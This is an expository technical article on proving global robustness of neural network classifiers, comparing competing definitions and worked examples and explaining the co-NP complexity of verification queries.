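# Global robustness verification of neural networks over the whole input domain

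## Robustness at one input and robustness at every input

Global robustness verification is the attempt to prove that, for any input in a neural network's input domain, a small change to the input cannot change the output by more than a stated amount. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses proofs rather than test examples to establish properties of programs. The problem grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies them.

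Most verification research deals with one input at a time. A program takes a photograph, considers every image within a small distance of it, and tries to prove that the network puts all of them in the same class. A successful proof establishes local robustness at that photograph but not at any other. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, argue that a network in use will very likely receive inputs far from any its developers had, and that local proofs guarantee nothing about those inputs. A global proof would cover them in advance.

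### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A classifier is a function f that maps each input in a box to a list of scores called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The box is usually [0,1]^d, so each input is d numbers between 0 and 1, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels. A ReLU network computes its logits by alternating weighted sums with max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning the box divides into regions within which every logit is a linear function of the input.

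Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work through a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), output = z₁ + z₂

A second logit turns this into a classifier. Logit A is z₁ + z₂, and logit B is the constant 1. At the input (0.9, 0.2), the hidden units have the values 1.1 and 0.7, so logit A is 1.8, which is greater than 1, and the class is A. At (0.2, 0.6), the hidden units have the values 0.8 and 0, so logit A is 0.8 and the class is B.

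The margin is the top logit minus the next highest, which is 0.8 at the first input and 0.2 at the second. The confidence is the largest probability given by softmax, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. It is 0.69 at the first input and 0.55 at the second. A margin has no fixed upper limit, but a softmax confidence cannot exceed 1. The two measures are easy to mix up, partly because *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) calls a difference of logits "class confidence".

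The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie. In the example, it runs along x₁ = 0.5 from the bottom edge of the square to the centre, then diagonally to the top left corner. Confidence along it is 0.5.

A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The radius ε is the largest change under consideration, and the set of points within ε of a given point is called a ball. With two coordinates, the ball is a square under ℓ∞ and a disc under ℓ2. The choice of norm matters more as the number of coordinates grows. In an image made of 3,072 numbers, changing every number by ε is a change of size ε in ℓ∞ but about 55ε in ℓ2, so radii in the two norms are not directly comparable.

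The Lipschitz constant of a function, which links margins to distances, is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs in a region. For logit A over the whole square, it is 2 in either norm. Logit B is constant, so an input with margin m keeps its class under any change smaller than m/2. For (0.9, 0.2) this gives a safe distance of 0.4, the exact distance to the boundary. For (0.2, 0.6) it gives 0.1, which is exact in ℓ∞ but an underestimate in ℓ2, where the boundary is about 0.14 away. Because the steepest part of the function sets the constant for the whole region, the distances it gives are safe but often shorter than the true ones.

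### The local question

Local robustness at a given input x, with radius ε, is the statement

for all x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x′)) = class(f(x))

Only x′ varies. The reference input x is fixed before the analysis starts, and running the network on x once gives its class.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, restates this as a minimisation. For each rival class, the reference class's logit minus the rival's is minimised over the ball. If all these minima are positive, no point in the ball can change class. At (0.9, 0.2) with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, x₁ stays between 0.8 and 1, logit A is at least 1.6, and the smallest difference is 0.6, so the network is locally robust there. It is not locally robust at (0.52, 0.2) with the same radius, because the ball contains (0.42, 0.2), where logit A is only 0.84 and the class is B.

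The first of those checks was easy because the difference x₁ − x₂ is positive throughout the ball around (0.9, 0.2), so the second hidden unit never switches off and the network is linear on the whole ball. Over the full square, the same difference runs from −1 to 1. The unit is then unstable, which means that its input can have either sign within the region under analysis, and no single linear formula describes the unit there. Most of the work in verification goes into handling unstable units, and larger regions tend to have more of them.

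### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns one of three answers. "Proved" means the property holds for every input in the region. "Violated" normally comes with a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks the property. "Unknown" means the method was too coarse to decide or time ran out.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A sound verifier therefore never returns "proved" wrongly, and a complete one, given enough time, never has to return "unknown". Neither quality is very useful alone. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound, and one that returned "proved" whenever it failed to find a counterexample would be complete in the sense of Szász and colleagues, although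 its "proved" answers would guarantee nothing.

In the small network, logit A never exceeds 2 over the whole square. Athavale and colleagues bound it with a standard technique that replaces each unstable unit with a simpler region containing all its possible values, and they get a range from 0 to 3. The range is sound because it contains every value the logit can take, but it is too wide to prove that the logit stays below 2.2. A verifier relying on it would have to return "unknown" even though the property is true.

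The usual remedy is branch and bound. Splitting the square along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ makes the second unit linear in each half, so each half yields the exact limit of 2. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the general loop, which bounds the problem, stops if the bound suffices, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats. Coarse bounds also produce spurious counterexamples, which are apparent violations that never occur in the real network. Running the network on the suspect input shows whether the violation is real.

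A real counterexample is therefore easy to confirm. A proof is harder to confirm, and most tools output nothing that an outsider could check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, where a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When tools disagree, they side with the tool reporting a violation only if a test run confirms its counterexample. This procedure would not catch a violation that every tool missed, so some of the benchmarks contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or left out a counterexample. Agate, an early-stage tool with a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, had 955 such failures, and the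 winner, α,β-CROWN, had 1. Even when an algorithm is proven sound, the program that implements it can have bugs.

There is also a gap between the network that verifiers analyse, which computes with exact real numbers, and the network in use, which rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues deliberately sabotaged networks to detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. Ordinary networks are not built this way, but a proof about the mathematical function still does not automatically hold for the network as it runs on a machine.

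### What "70% certified" counts

Papers usually report local robustness as a percentage on a standard test set, and they often reuse the same few datasets and networks.

- ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 hidden units, which turn 5 numbers about two aircraft into one of five turn advisories.
- MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, each made of 784 grey values.
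- CIFAR-10, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing; with three colour values per pixel, a network receives 3,072 inputs.
- HAR stands for human activity recognition: from 561 sensor features, a network names one of six activities, such as walking or sitting. The data are the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), recordings of 30 volunteers who wore a phone at the waist.

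A certified percentage is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at the chosen radius. The verifier runs once on each image, so "70% certified" on the CIFAR-10 test set means that 7,000 particular images met both conditions.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, as figures from the 2026 competition show. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which lets each colour value change by up to two steps on its scale of 0 to 255. Verification timed out after 1,000 seconds on another 658 images, so the share that is robust lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version of the network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but 1,433 of its images timed out, so its robust share could be as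 high as 74.61%. It is therefore unknown which network is more robust on these images.

Li and colleagues explain that attacks overestimate robustness, because an attack that fails may have missed an adversarial example, while verification underestimates it. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) therefore treats certified accuracy as a lower bound on a classifier's expected robustness, which is an average over inputs like those in the test set. If the test images are a fair sample, 66% is reasonable evidence about the next thousand images from the same source, taken together. It doesn't establish robustness at any particular image, which requires running the verifier on that image, and it isn't evidence about inputs of a different kind. A larger test set would not establish robustness at every input either, because covering a space of 3,072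 dimensions takes far more balls than any computation could check.

### The global question

The global question removes the reference input. In its plainest form it reads

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Both inputs now range over the whole domain. No classifier that uses more than one class can satisfy this definition literally, because some pair of close inputs always lies on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Researchers have therefore proposed several weaker versions, all of which still let both inputs vary.

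The second variable makes global robustness a different kind of property. In program verification, a safety property is one that a single run can violate. Local robustness is a safety property because the reference input fixes the expected class, so one run that returns a different class violates it. Boetius and Leue point out that global robustness has no such fixed class. Suppose the small network returns A at (0.52, 0.2) and B at (0.42, 0.2). Neither result violates global robustness on its own, but together they violate it at radius 0.1, because the inputs are 0.1 apart and receive different classes. A property that takes two runs to violate is a two-safety property, the simplest case of a hyperproperty, which relates several runs of a program to one another.

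*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses self-composition, a standard method for such properties in computer security, where questions about information flow also require comparing two runs. The method combines two copies of the network, with separate inputs that must lie within ε of each other, into one larger network. A pair of runs of the original is then a single run of the larger network, so ordinary verification methods apply. The drawback is the larger network's size, which for a HAR network means 1,122 inputs and twice the hidden units. More of those units are also unstable, because the analysis must cover the whole domain instead of a small ball.

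The size of the region and the number of runs are separate difficulties. The property "the confidence is at least 0.6 on every input" covers the whole domain, but a single run can refute it. The competition includes a benchmark of this sort on neural safety certificates for control systems, which requires a property to hold at every point of a bounded state space with two to six dimensions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's standard file format could not express two-run properties, or any others involving several applications of the same network, until its second version came out in 2026.

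### Kinds of evidence

Research on global robustness relies on several kinds of evidence, which differ in strength. A mathematical proof holds for every network that meets its assumptions, and only a proof can show that some guarantee is impossible. A solver run that ends in "proved" establishes only one property of one network on one domain, provided the tool is sound. If the run times out, the property remains open, and the result shows only that the tool could not settle it in the time allowed.

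Training experiments show that networks with a given guarantee exist and how much accuracy they lose to get it. When such an experiment fails, a better training method might still succeed. Sampling can find a violation, which disproves the guarantee, or estimate how common violations are among inputs drawn in a particular way, but no finite sample rules out a violation it missed. Systems in use show which guarantees engineers find practical and worthwhile, but a good service record covers only the inputs a system has received so far.

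## Competing definitions of global robustness

The plain definition of global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to have the same class. On a connected domain, meaning one without gaps, only a classifier that puts every input in the same class can satisfy it. If a classifier puts inputs a and b in different classes, the class must change somewhere along any sequence of inputs from a to b. In a box-shaped domain, the straight line from a to b stays inside the domain, so we can choose a sequence along it whose consecutive points are at most ε apart. Two consecutive points then have different classes, which violates the definition.

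The argument works for every ε above zero and every classifier, continuous or not, and it leads to a violation quickly. The small two-input network of the previous section puts (0.9, 0.2) in class A and (0.2, 0.6) in class B, which are 0.7 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Each step runs the network on the midpoint of the line segment between the two inputs and keeps the half whose ends have different classes. After three steps, the ends are (0.55, 0.4) in class A and (0.4625, 0.45) in class B. They are less than 0.1 apart, so the network violates the plain definition at ε = 0.1.

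The definition can still work if the domain has large enough gaps. Athavale and colleagues explained in 2024 that some fairness verifiers rely on such gaps. These tools divide the inputs by categorical features and compare only inputs in the same category. A network then passes only if it gives all inputs in a category the same class. This approach does not help with data that has no categories. The gaps between digital images are also too small. Colour values come in steps of 1/255, so the walk from a to b is possible whenever ε is at least 1/255. In text, the steps are single edits.

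Another solution, though hardly a practical one, is to allow ties. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) counts an input with two equal top logits as a member of both classes. In Wurm's example, the input is a real number x, and the first logit rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1/2 at x = −1/2, stays there until x = 1/2, and then rises to 1 at x = 1. (The printed formula for the last stretch, x − 1, must be a misprint for x.) The second logit is 1 minus the first. Both classes fit everywhere between −1/2 and 1/2, so any two inputs at most 1 apart have a class in common. If a single class must fit the whole ball around each input, the radius falls to 1/2. Wurm calls such functions "very artificial", because the two logits have to be exactly equal across a whole strip of inputs, which ordinary training does not produce.

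### A test case for the weaker definitions

The differences between the weaker definitions are easy to calculate for a classifier with one input. Let the input x be any real number, with logit A equal to x and logit B equal to 0. The classifier predicts A when x is at least 0 and B otherwise. Its margin is |x|, which is also the distance to the decision boundary. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e^−|x|), which exceeds 0.75 when |x| is greater than ln 3, about 1.10. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues used this classifier to distinguish between two of the definitions below, with a confidence threshold of τ = 0.75 and a radius of ε = 1.5.

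### Output stability

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, leave the class out of the definition and limit how far the logits may move:

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ δ for every logit i

Here δ is the input radius and ε is the output change. Under this definition, two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary need only have similar scores. The definition also uses one pair of numbers, δ and ε, for the whole domain. Under local robustness, the radius has to be chosen separately for each input, because a suitable radius is large deep inside a class and tiny near its edge.

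Researchers still use output stability as a definition. Fukuda and colleagues verify it one output at a time, and give the example of adaptive cruise control, where a slight change in the surroundings should not drastically change the control action. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, replace the yes-or-no question with a measurement by fixing the input radius and seeking the smallest δ that bounds the output change.

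In the one-input classifier, logit A changes by exactly as much as the input, so δ equals ε, or 1.5. This bound does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. Moving x from 0.1 to −0.1 changes logit A by only 0.2 but flips the prediction from A to B. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore consider output stability the wrong property for classifiers. The value of δ also depends on the scale of the logits, so dividing every logit by 1,000 divides δ by 1,000 without changing any prediction.

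A Lipschitz bound is a stronger form of the same idea:

for all x and x′: |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every logit i

The Lipschitz condition implies output stability at every radius ε, with δ = Lε. In the one-input classifier, L is 1. Wurm points out that requiring the inequality only for pairs within ε gives the same condition, whatever ε is, because the line between any two inputs can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The logit changes by at most L times the length of each step, so over the whole line it changes by at most L times the line's length. Output stability at a single radius is weaker, because it allows a logit to jump by δ between inputs that are arbitrarily close together.

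### Abstention

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give the classifier an extra output ⊥, with which it declines to name a class. If F(x) is the classifier's answer, either a class or ⊥, their definition reads

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(x′) or F(x) = ⊥ or F(x′) = ⊥

The walk from a to b no longer produces a contradiction, because it can pass from A to ⊥ and from ⊥ to B. The classifier must keep its classes more than ε apart and abstain in between. In the one-input classifier, abstaining when |x| ≤ ε/2 is enough. For ε = 1.5, this is the interval from −0.75 to 0.75.

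A system can use certificates of local robustness to decide when to abstain. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier is locally robust with radius r at two inputs it assigns to different classes, those inputs are more than 2r apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within r of both and would have to be in both classes. So a system that abstains wherever it can't certify a radius of ε/2 satisfies the definition at ε. Leino and colleagues build this check into the network and train the network with it in place.

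One drawback is that some inputs get no answer. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain, for instance by moving x from 0.8 to 0.7. A user who receives A at 0.8 learns that no input within 1.5 receives B. This is weaker than local robustness of the original classifier at that radius, which does not hold because without abstention the class changes only 0.8 away. However, Boetius and Leue think the definition may suit some applications better than output stability, because it does not require robustness on inputs that are pure noise.

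### Confidence thresholds

A network ought to be unsure near its decision boundary. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues used this expectation to exclude the troublesome inputs, with a definition now known as asymmetric confidence-based global robustness:

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > τ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Athavale and colleagues took the idea from Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), who train detectors for spam and for web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*. When such a detector rates a sample malicious with a confidence of, say, 0.98, changes to features that an attacker can easily alter must not make the verdict benign. For mining pages, one such feature is the name of a hash function, which an attacker can hide behind an alias. Chen and colleagues don't limit the size of these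 changes and protect only the malicious verdict, whereas Athavale and colleagues set a tolerance for each feature and protect every class.

With τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the one-input classifier violates the asymmetric property. At x = 1.1 the class is A with a confidence just above 0.75, but at −0.4, which is 1.5 away, the class is B. The confidence at −0.4 is only 0.60, and in 2026 Athavale and colleagues argued that many systems could tolerate such a change. In their illustration, a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, and altering a few pixels makes it 60% confident that the image shows a cat. If the system rejects every prediction below 80%, nobody acts on the wrong answer. Their symmetric definition therefore requires both predictions to be confident:

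for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > τ and conf(f(x′)) > τ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

In the one-input classifier, confident inputs in different classes are more than 2 ln 3 (about 2.20) apart, so the symmetric property holds at ε = 1.5. The asymmetric property holds only for radii up to ln 3 (about 1.10). The symmetric property is weaker, but it is reasonable for a system that rejects low-confidence predictions. A system that always acts on the top class will act on the cat prediction even when confidence is low, and symmetric robustness does not prevent this.

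### The smallest sufficient margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the margin and do not fix a threshold in advance. For a class c, let margin_c(x) be logit c minus the highest other logit. For changes within an ε-ball, the classifier is robust for class c at margin m if

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and margin_c(x) ≥ m, then class(f(x′)) = c

The minimal globally robust bound is the smallest m for which this holds. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compare finding this bound to finding the largest safe radius at an input, rather than testing a given radius. Their definition also covers changes that no ball describes well, such as brightening or shifting an image. A targeted version rules out only certain mistakes, so a designer can allow the network to mistake a dog for a cat but not for a truck.

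In the one-input classifier, the minimal bound for class A is ε. An input with a margin of at least ε stays at or above 0 after any allowed change, while an input with a smaller margin can cross the boundary. For class B, any bound above ε works, but ε itself does not, because an input at −ε can move to 0, where the tie goes to A.

A bound of this kind does not protect inputs with smaller margins. It also covers images of noise because, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note, there is generally no formal description of the meaningful images. A single noise image with a large margin and a neighbour in another class can therefore raise the bound for every real photograph.

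Researchers can look for the smallest confidence threshold in the same way, and Athavale and colleagues did so in 2024 by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. For the one-input classifier, the exact values follow from the formulas:

| Quantity | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in a logit (δ) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Inputs on which it abstains | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 0.75 | −1.25 to 1.25 |
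| Smallest τ, asymmetric | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Smallest τ, symmetric | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Minimal margin | about 1 | about 1.5 | about 2.5 |

### Which definitions imply which

Output stability implies robustness above a certain margin. If no logit moves by more than δ, the top logit falls by at most δ and any other logit rises by at most δ, so the prediction cannot change when the margin is greater than 2δ. A smaller margin is sometimes enough, such as δ in the one-input classifier, where only one logit moves. The converse is false, because a logit can jump from 10 to 1,000 deep inside class A without affecting any prediction.

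Chen and colleagues use a similar implication in training. Their detector gives each sample a single score and classifies it as malicious if the score is 0 or above. If a sigmoid function turns scores into probabilities, a confidence of 0.98 corresponds to a score of about 3.89. They train the detector to limit how far cheap changes can lower the score. If that limit is 3.89, a sample with a confidence of at least 0.98 stays at 0 or above and is still classified as malicious.

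Margins can be converted to softmax confidences and back, but the conversion is inexact when there are more than two classes. An input with margin m has a confidence of at most 1/(1 + e^−m), so robustness at margin m for every class implies the asymmetric property at τ = 1/(1 + e^−m). With two classes, the confidence is exactly 1/(1 + e^−m), and the two properties are the same except when the margin is exactly m. With K classes, the confidence can be as low as 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^−m), when all the other classes score equally. In a ten-class network, an input with a margin of 2.2 can have any confidence from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The asymmetric property at τ = 0.9 therefore guarantees robustness only for margins above 4.4.

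Athavale and colleagues proved in 2026 that the asymmetric property implies the symmetric one for the same ε and any threshold at least as high. This follows because the symmetric formula only adds a condition that a pair must meet to count as a violation. The midpoint argument of Leino and colleagues gives a stronger result on a box. Under the asymmetric property, the network is locally robust with radius ε at every confident input. Confident inputs in different classes are therefore more than 2ε apart, which is the symmetric property at twice the radius. For the one-input classifier, the factor is exactly two.

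The symmetric property does not imply the asymmetric one, however large the radius at which the symmetric property holds. If the one-input classifier is restricted to inputs from −1 to 5 and τ stays at 0.75, confidence in class B never exceeds 0.73. No two confident inputs then have different classes, so the symmetric property holds at every radius. But the asymmetric property already fails at radius 1.2, because x = 1.1 and x′ = −0.1 have different classes.

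Symmetric robustness is also a special case of the abstention definition, in which the system answers ⊥ whenever its confidence is τ or lower. A pair of inputs violates the abstention definition when the inputs are within ε of each other, both receive an answer other than ⊥, and the answers differ. Under this confidence rule, exactly the same pairs violate the symmetric property. The abstention definition is more general because the rule for abstaining can use something other than softmax confidence, such as a verifier's result.

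### Guarantees that hold vacuously

A guarantee holds vacuously when no input meets its conditions. As Leino and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier that always abstains satisfies the abstention definition. They therefore also report certified accuracy, which they call verified-robust accuracy and which falls with every abstention. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) addresses the problem by defining risk so that a classifier may reject an input that an attacker has altered, but rejecting an unaltered one counts as an error.

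Confidence-based definitions have the same weakness, because a network whose confidence never exceeds τ satisfies both versions at every radius. For example, if the one-input classifier is restricted to inputs from −5 to 5, dividing its logits by 10 keeps its confidence at or below 0.62. Both properties then hold at τ = 0.75, although every prediction stays the same.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, found vacuous guarantees in practice. They trained networks of Boolean gates and measured confidence as the winning class's share of the output bits that are on. A solver searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which the asymmetric property had no counterexample, and the researchers then checked whether any input could reach that threshold. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census data whether a person earns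 more than $50,000, they divided each numerical feature into at most 20 steps. No input reached the threshold when each feature could move by 4 or 5 steps. On a version with five income classes, at least some of the networks had inputs that reached it. They note that Athavale and colleagues (2024) did not make this check.

Finding one confident input is a weak test, however. A network that confidently puts every input in the same class passes it and satisfies every definition, including the plain one. This matters for two of the 2024 results, in which Athavale and colleagues proved the asymmetric property for an Adult network and for a network that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, at confidence thresholds above 0.5. With two classes, every input off the decision boundary has a confidence above 0.5. A threshold only slightly above 0.5 therefore makes the property close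 to the plain definition, which a network can satisfy only if its class never changes as the continuous features vary. A reader needs to know how often the network predicts each class to interpret such a proof.

For a confidence-based guarantee, researchers should report the share of test inputs above τ, broken down by predicted class. The breakdown is essential for the symmetric property, which holds trivially unless at least two classes have confident inputs. For an abstaining classifier, they should report the abstention rate alongside verified-robust accuracy. For output stability and the minimal margin, they should compare the bounds with the margins of test inputs. If an allowed change can flip even the input with the largest margin, the minimal bound lies above every margin the network produces, so the guarantee covers no inputs.

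These shares describe a sample of inputs, and some researchers define global robustness as a statistic of this kind. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) treats it as a risk over a distribution of inputs, and Kresse and colleagues mention an earlier method that averages the largest safe radius over a test set. An average can be excellent while some inputs remain easy to attack, so it does not guarantee robustness for every input.

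### Consistency without correctness

All the definitions above, from output stability to the minimal margin, compare a network's answers only with one another. Swapping the names of two classes in a network that classifies every input correctly would leave its guarantees valid but make its answers for those classes wrong. Verified-robust accuracy does use the true labels, but only for the test inputs.

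Robustness can conflict with correctness. Suppose the true class in the one-input problem changes at x = 0. A classifier that satisfies the abstention definition at ε = 1.5 must then abstain or be wrong on at least one of the inputs 0.5 and −0.5, because they are only 1 apart and have different true classes.

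## Complexity of global queries compared with local ones

Wurm proved in 2024 that, for ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm, checking output stability over the whole domain belongs to the same complexity class as checking local robustness at a single input, even though the global query has an extra free input. Verifiers can nonetheless handle far larger networks in local queries than in global ones. This is possible because a complexity class describes how the worst cases scale, not how long a verifier takes on a particular network.

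### NP, co-NP and completeness

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the time needed to answer them grows with their length. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause, where a clause is three literals joined by "or" and a literal is a variable or its negation. A satisfying assignment is a short proof of "yes", but nobody knows how to give short proofs for all the "no" answers.

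In co-NP, the "no" answers have the short proofs. Robustness questions fit this description, because a counterexample proves that a network is not robust.

A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one co-NP-complete problem would put all of NP and co-NP in P. Most researchers think this very unlikely, but nobody has proved it impossible.

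In 2017 Katz and colleagues described the verification of ReLU networks as NP-complete, where verification means deciding whether some input that meets one set of linear conditions leads to an output that meets another. Saelzer and Lange (2021) repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer. Robustness requires that no such input exists, so verifying it is a co-NP problem instead of an NP one. Wurm lists several problems as co-NP-complete, including local robustness, local output stability (a limit on how far the logits may move from their values at one given input), global output stability and network equivalence (whether two networks compute the same function).

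### Checking a violation in polynomial time

Proving that global output stability is in co-NP requires a short refutation for every false claim of stability. The obvious refutation is a pair of inputs that violates the claim, but their coordinates might take too many digits to write down. Wurm instead describes how the network behaves on the pair. The following procedure does this for the claim that no logit changes by more than δ between inputs within ε of each other.

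1. Guess, for every unit in both copies of the network, whether it is on or off.
2. Guess which logit changes by more than δ, and in which direction.
3. Write each unit as linear conditions. A unit that is on has an input of at least 0 and an output equal to that input. A unit that is off has an input of at most 0 and an output of 0.
4. Add the limits of the domain, the condition that each coordinate differs by at most ε between the copies, and the violated inequality.
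5. Solve the resulting linear program, which asks whether any numbers satisfy all these linear conditions at once.

Linear programs take polynomial time to solve, even when one of the conditions is a strict inequality. The program has a solution exactly when some pair of inputs produces the guessed pattern and violates the claim.

In the small two-input network from the first section, logit A is max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The claim that logit A changes by at most 0.15 when the inputs move by at most 0.1 is false. A correct guess for finding a counterexample is that both units are on in both copies of the network and that logit A is larger at the first input. Logit A then equals 2x₁, so the conditions require x₁ − x₁′ to be more than 0.075 and at most 0.1. The inputs (0.5, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2) meet the conditions, and their logits of 1.0 and 0.8 differ by 0.2.

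With a limit of 0.25 the claim is true, and this method can confirm it only by showing that every guess fails. The two copies have four units in total, which gives 16 patterns. Each pattern has two directions, so there are 32 linear programs to solve. Each unit added to the network multiplies this number by four. Verifiers can skip most patterns, but no verifier is known to take polynomial time on every network.

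### From a formula to a network

To show that global output stability is also co-NP-hard, Wurm translates any 3-SAT formula into a network whose output can change by a large amount only if some assignment satisfies the formula. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a simpler version of the network. For a formula with three variables and three clauses, such as

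(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c)

it has three inputs and 19 ReLU units. Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, but it can take any value in between.

The first layer computes a value for each literal. If x is the input for variable a, the literal "a" has the value 2(x − ½) and "not a" has the value 2(½ − x), both clipped to [0, 1]. At least one of the two is therefore always 0, and both are 0 at x = ½. The next layer adds the values of the three literals in each clause and caps the sum at 1. The output is the sum of these capped values over all clauses.

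| Input (a, b, c) | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At inputs made of 0s and 1s, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. At any other input, the output never exceeds the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies, because a literal that is false after rounding has the value 0 before it. For example, (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) rounds to (1, 1, 0), which fails to satisfy the third clause, and that clause already has the value 0 before rounding.

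For a network built from a formula with m clauses, the claim that the output never changes by more than m − ½ is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the output is m at that assignment and 0 at the all-½ point. If no assignment does, then at every input at least one clause has the value 0, so the output stays between 0 and m − 1. For example, the contradictory formula (a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a) gives a network whose output never exceeds 1. A fast test for global output stability could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

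The all-½ point matters because its output is 0 for every formula. Two Boolean inputs would not suffice, because the failing assignments may still satisfy all but one clause, leaving a gap of only 1.

Hard instances of global queries exist at every radius above zero, although Wurm's 2024 proof sets the radius to infinity. The proof compares a Boolean point with the point whose coordinates are all ½. These inputs are ½ apart in ℓ∞, so the proof also works at ε = ½. Scaling the inputs inside the network extends it to smaller radii. For example, if the network first multiplies its inputs by 100, then 0.01 represents 1, and the two inputs are 0.005 apart.

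Local output stability is hard for the same reason. If the reference input is the all-½ point, the ball of radius ½ is the whole cube, and the output leaves the range from 0 to m − ½ exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Verification can also be hard on a small ball. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is co-NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, on any input region that contains an open set, however small. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), verification is co-NP-complete even for networks only four units wide.

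### Rewriting a global query as a local one

Wurm's 2024 proof also translates a global query into a local one. It builds a larger network with two inputs, x and y, each as long as the original input. This network turns y into an offset between −ε and ε for each coordinate and adds it to x to get x′. (The printed formula reaches only half that range and needs a factor of 2.) It then runs the original network on x and x′ and outputs, for each logit and each direction, the amount by which the change exceeds δ, or 0 if it does not. The original network is stable exactly when the larger one outputs 0 on every input, so checking stability means checking whether the larger network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0.

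Checking equivalence reduces in turn to checking local robustness. The logits are the differences between the two networks' outputs, taken in both directions, plus a constant logit of 0. One of the differences exceeds the constant logit at an input exactly when the networks disagree there.

A local verifier could in principle answer any global query this way. However, it would still have to analyze two copies of the network, and over an infinite radius, so the translated query resembles checking a photograph at a radius of 2/255 only in form. Local and global queries belong to the same complexity class because "local" covers any ball around any input of any network, including balls that contain the whole domain.

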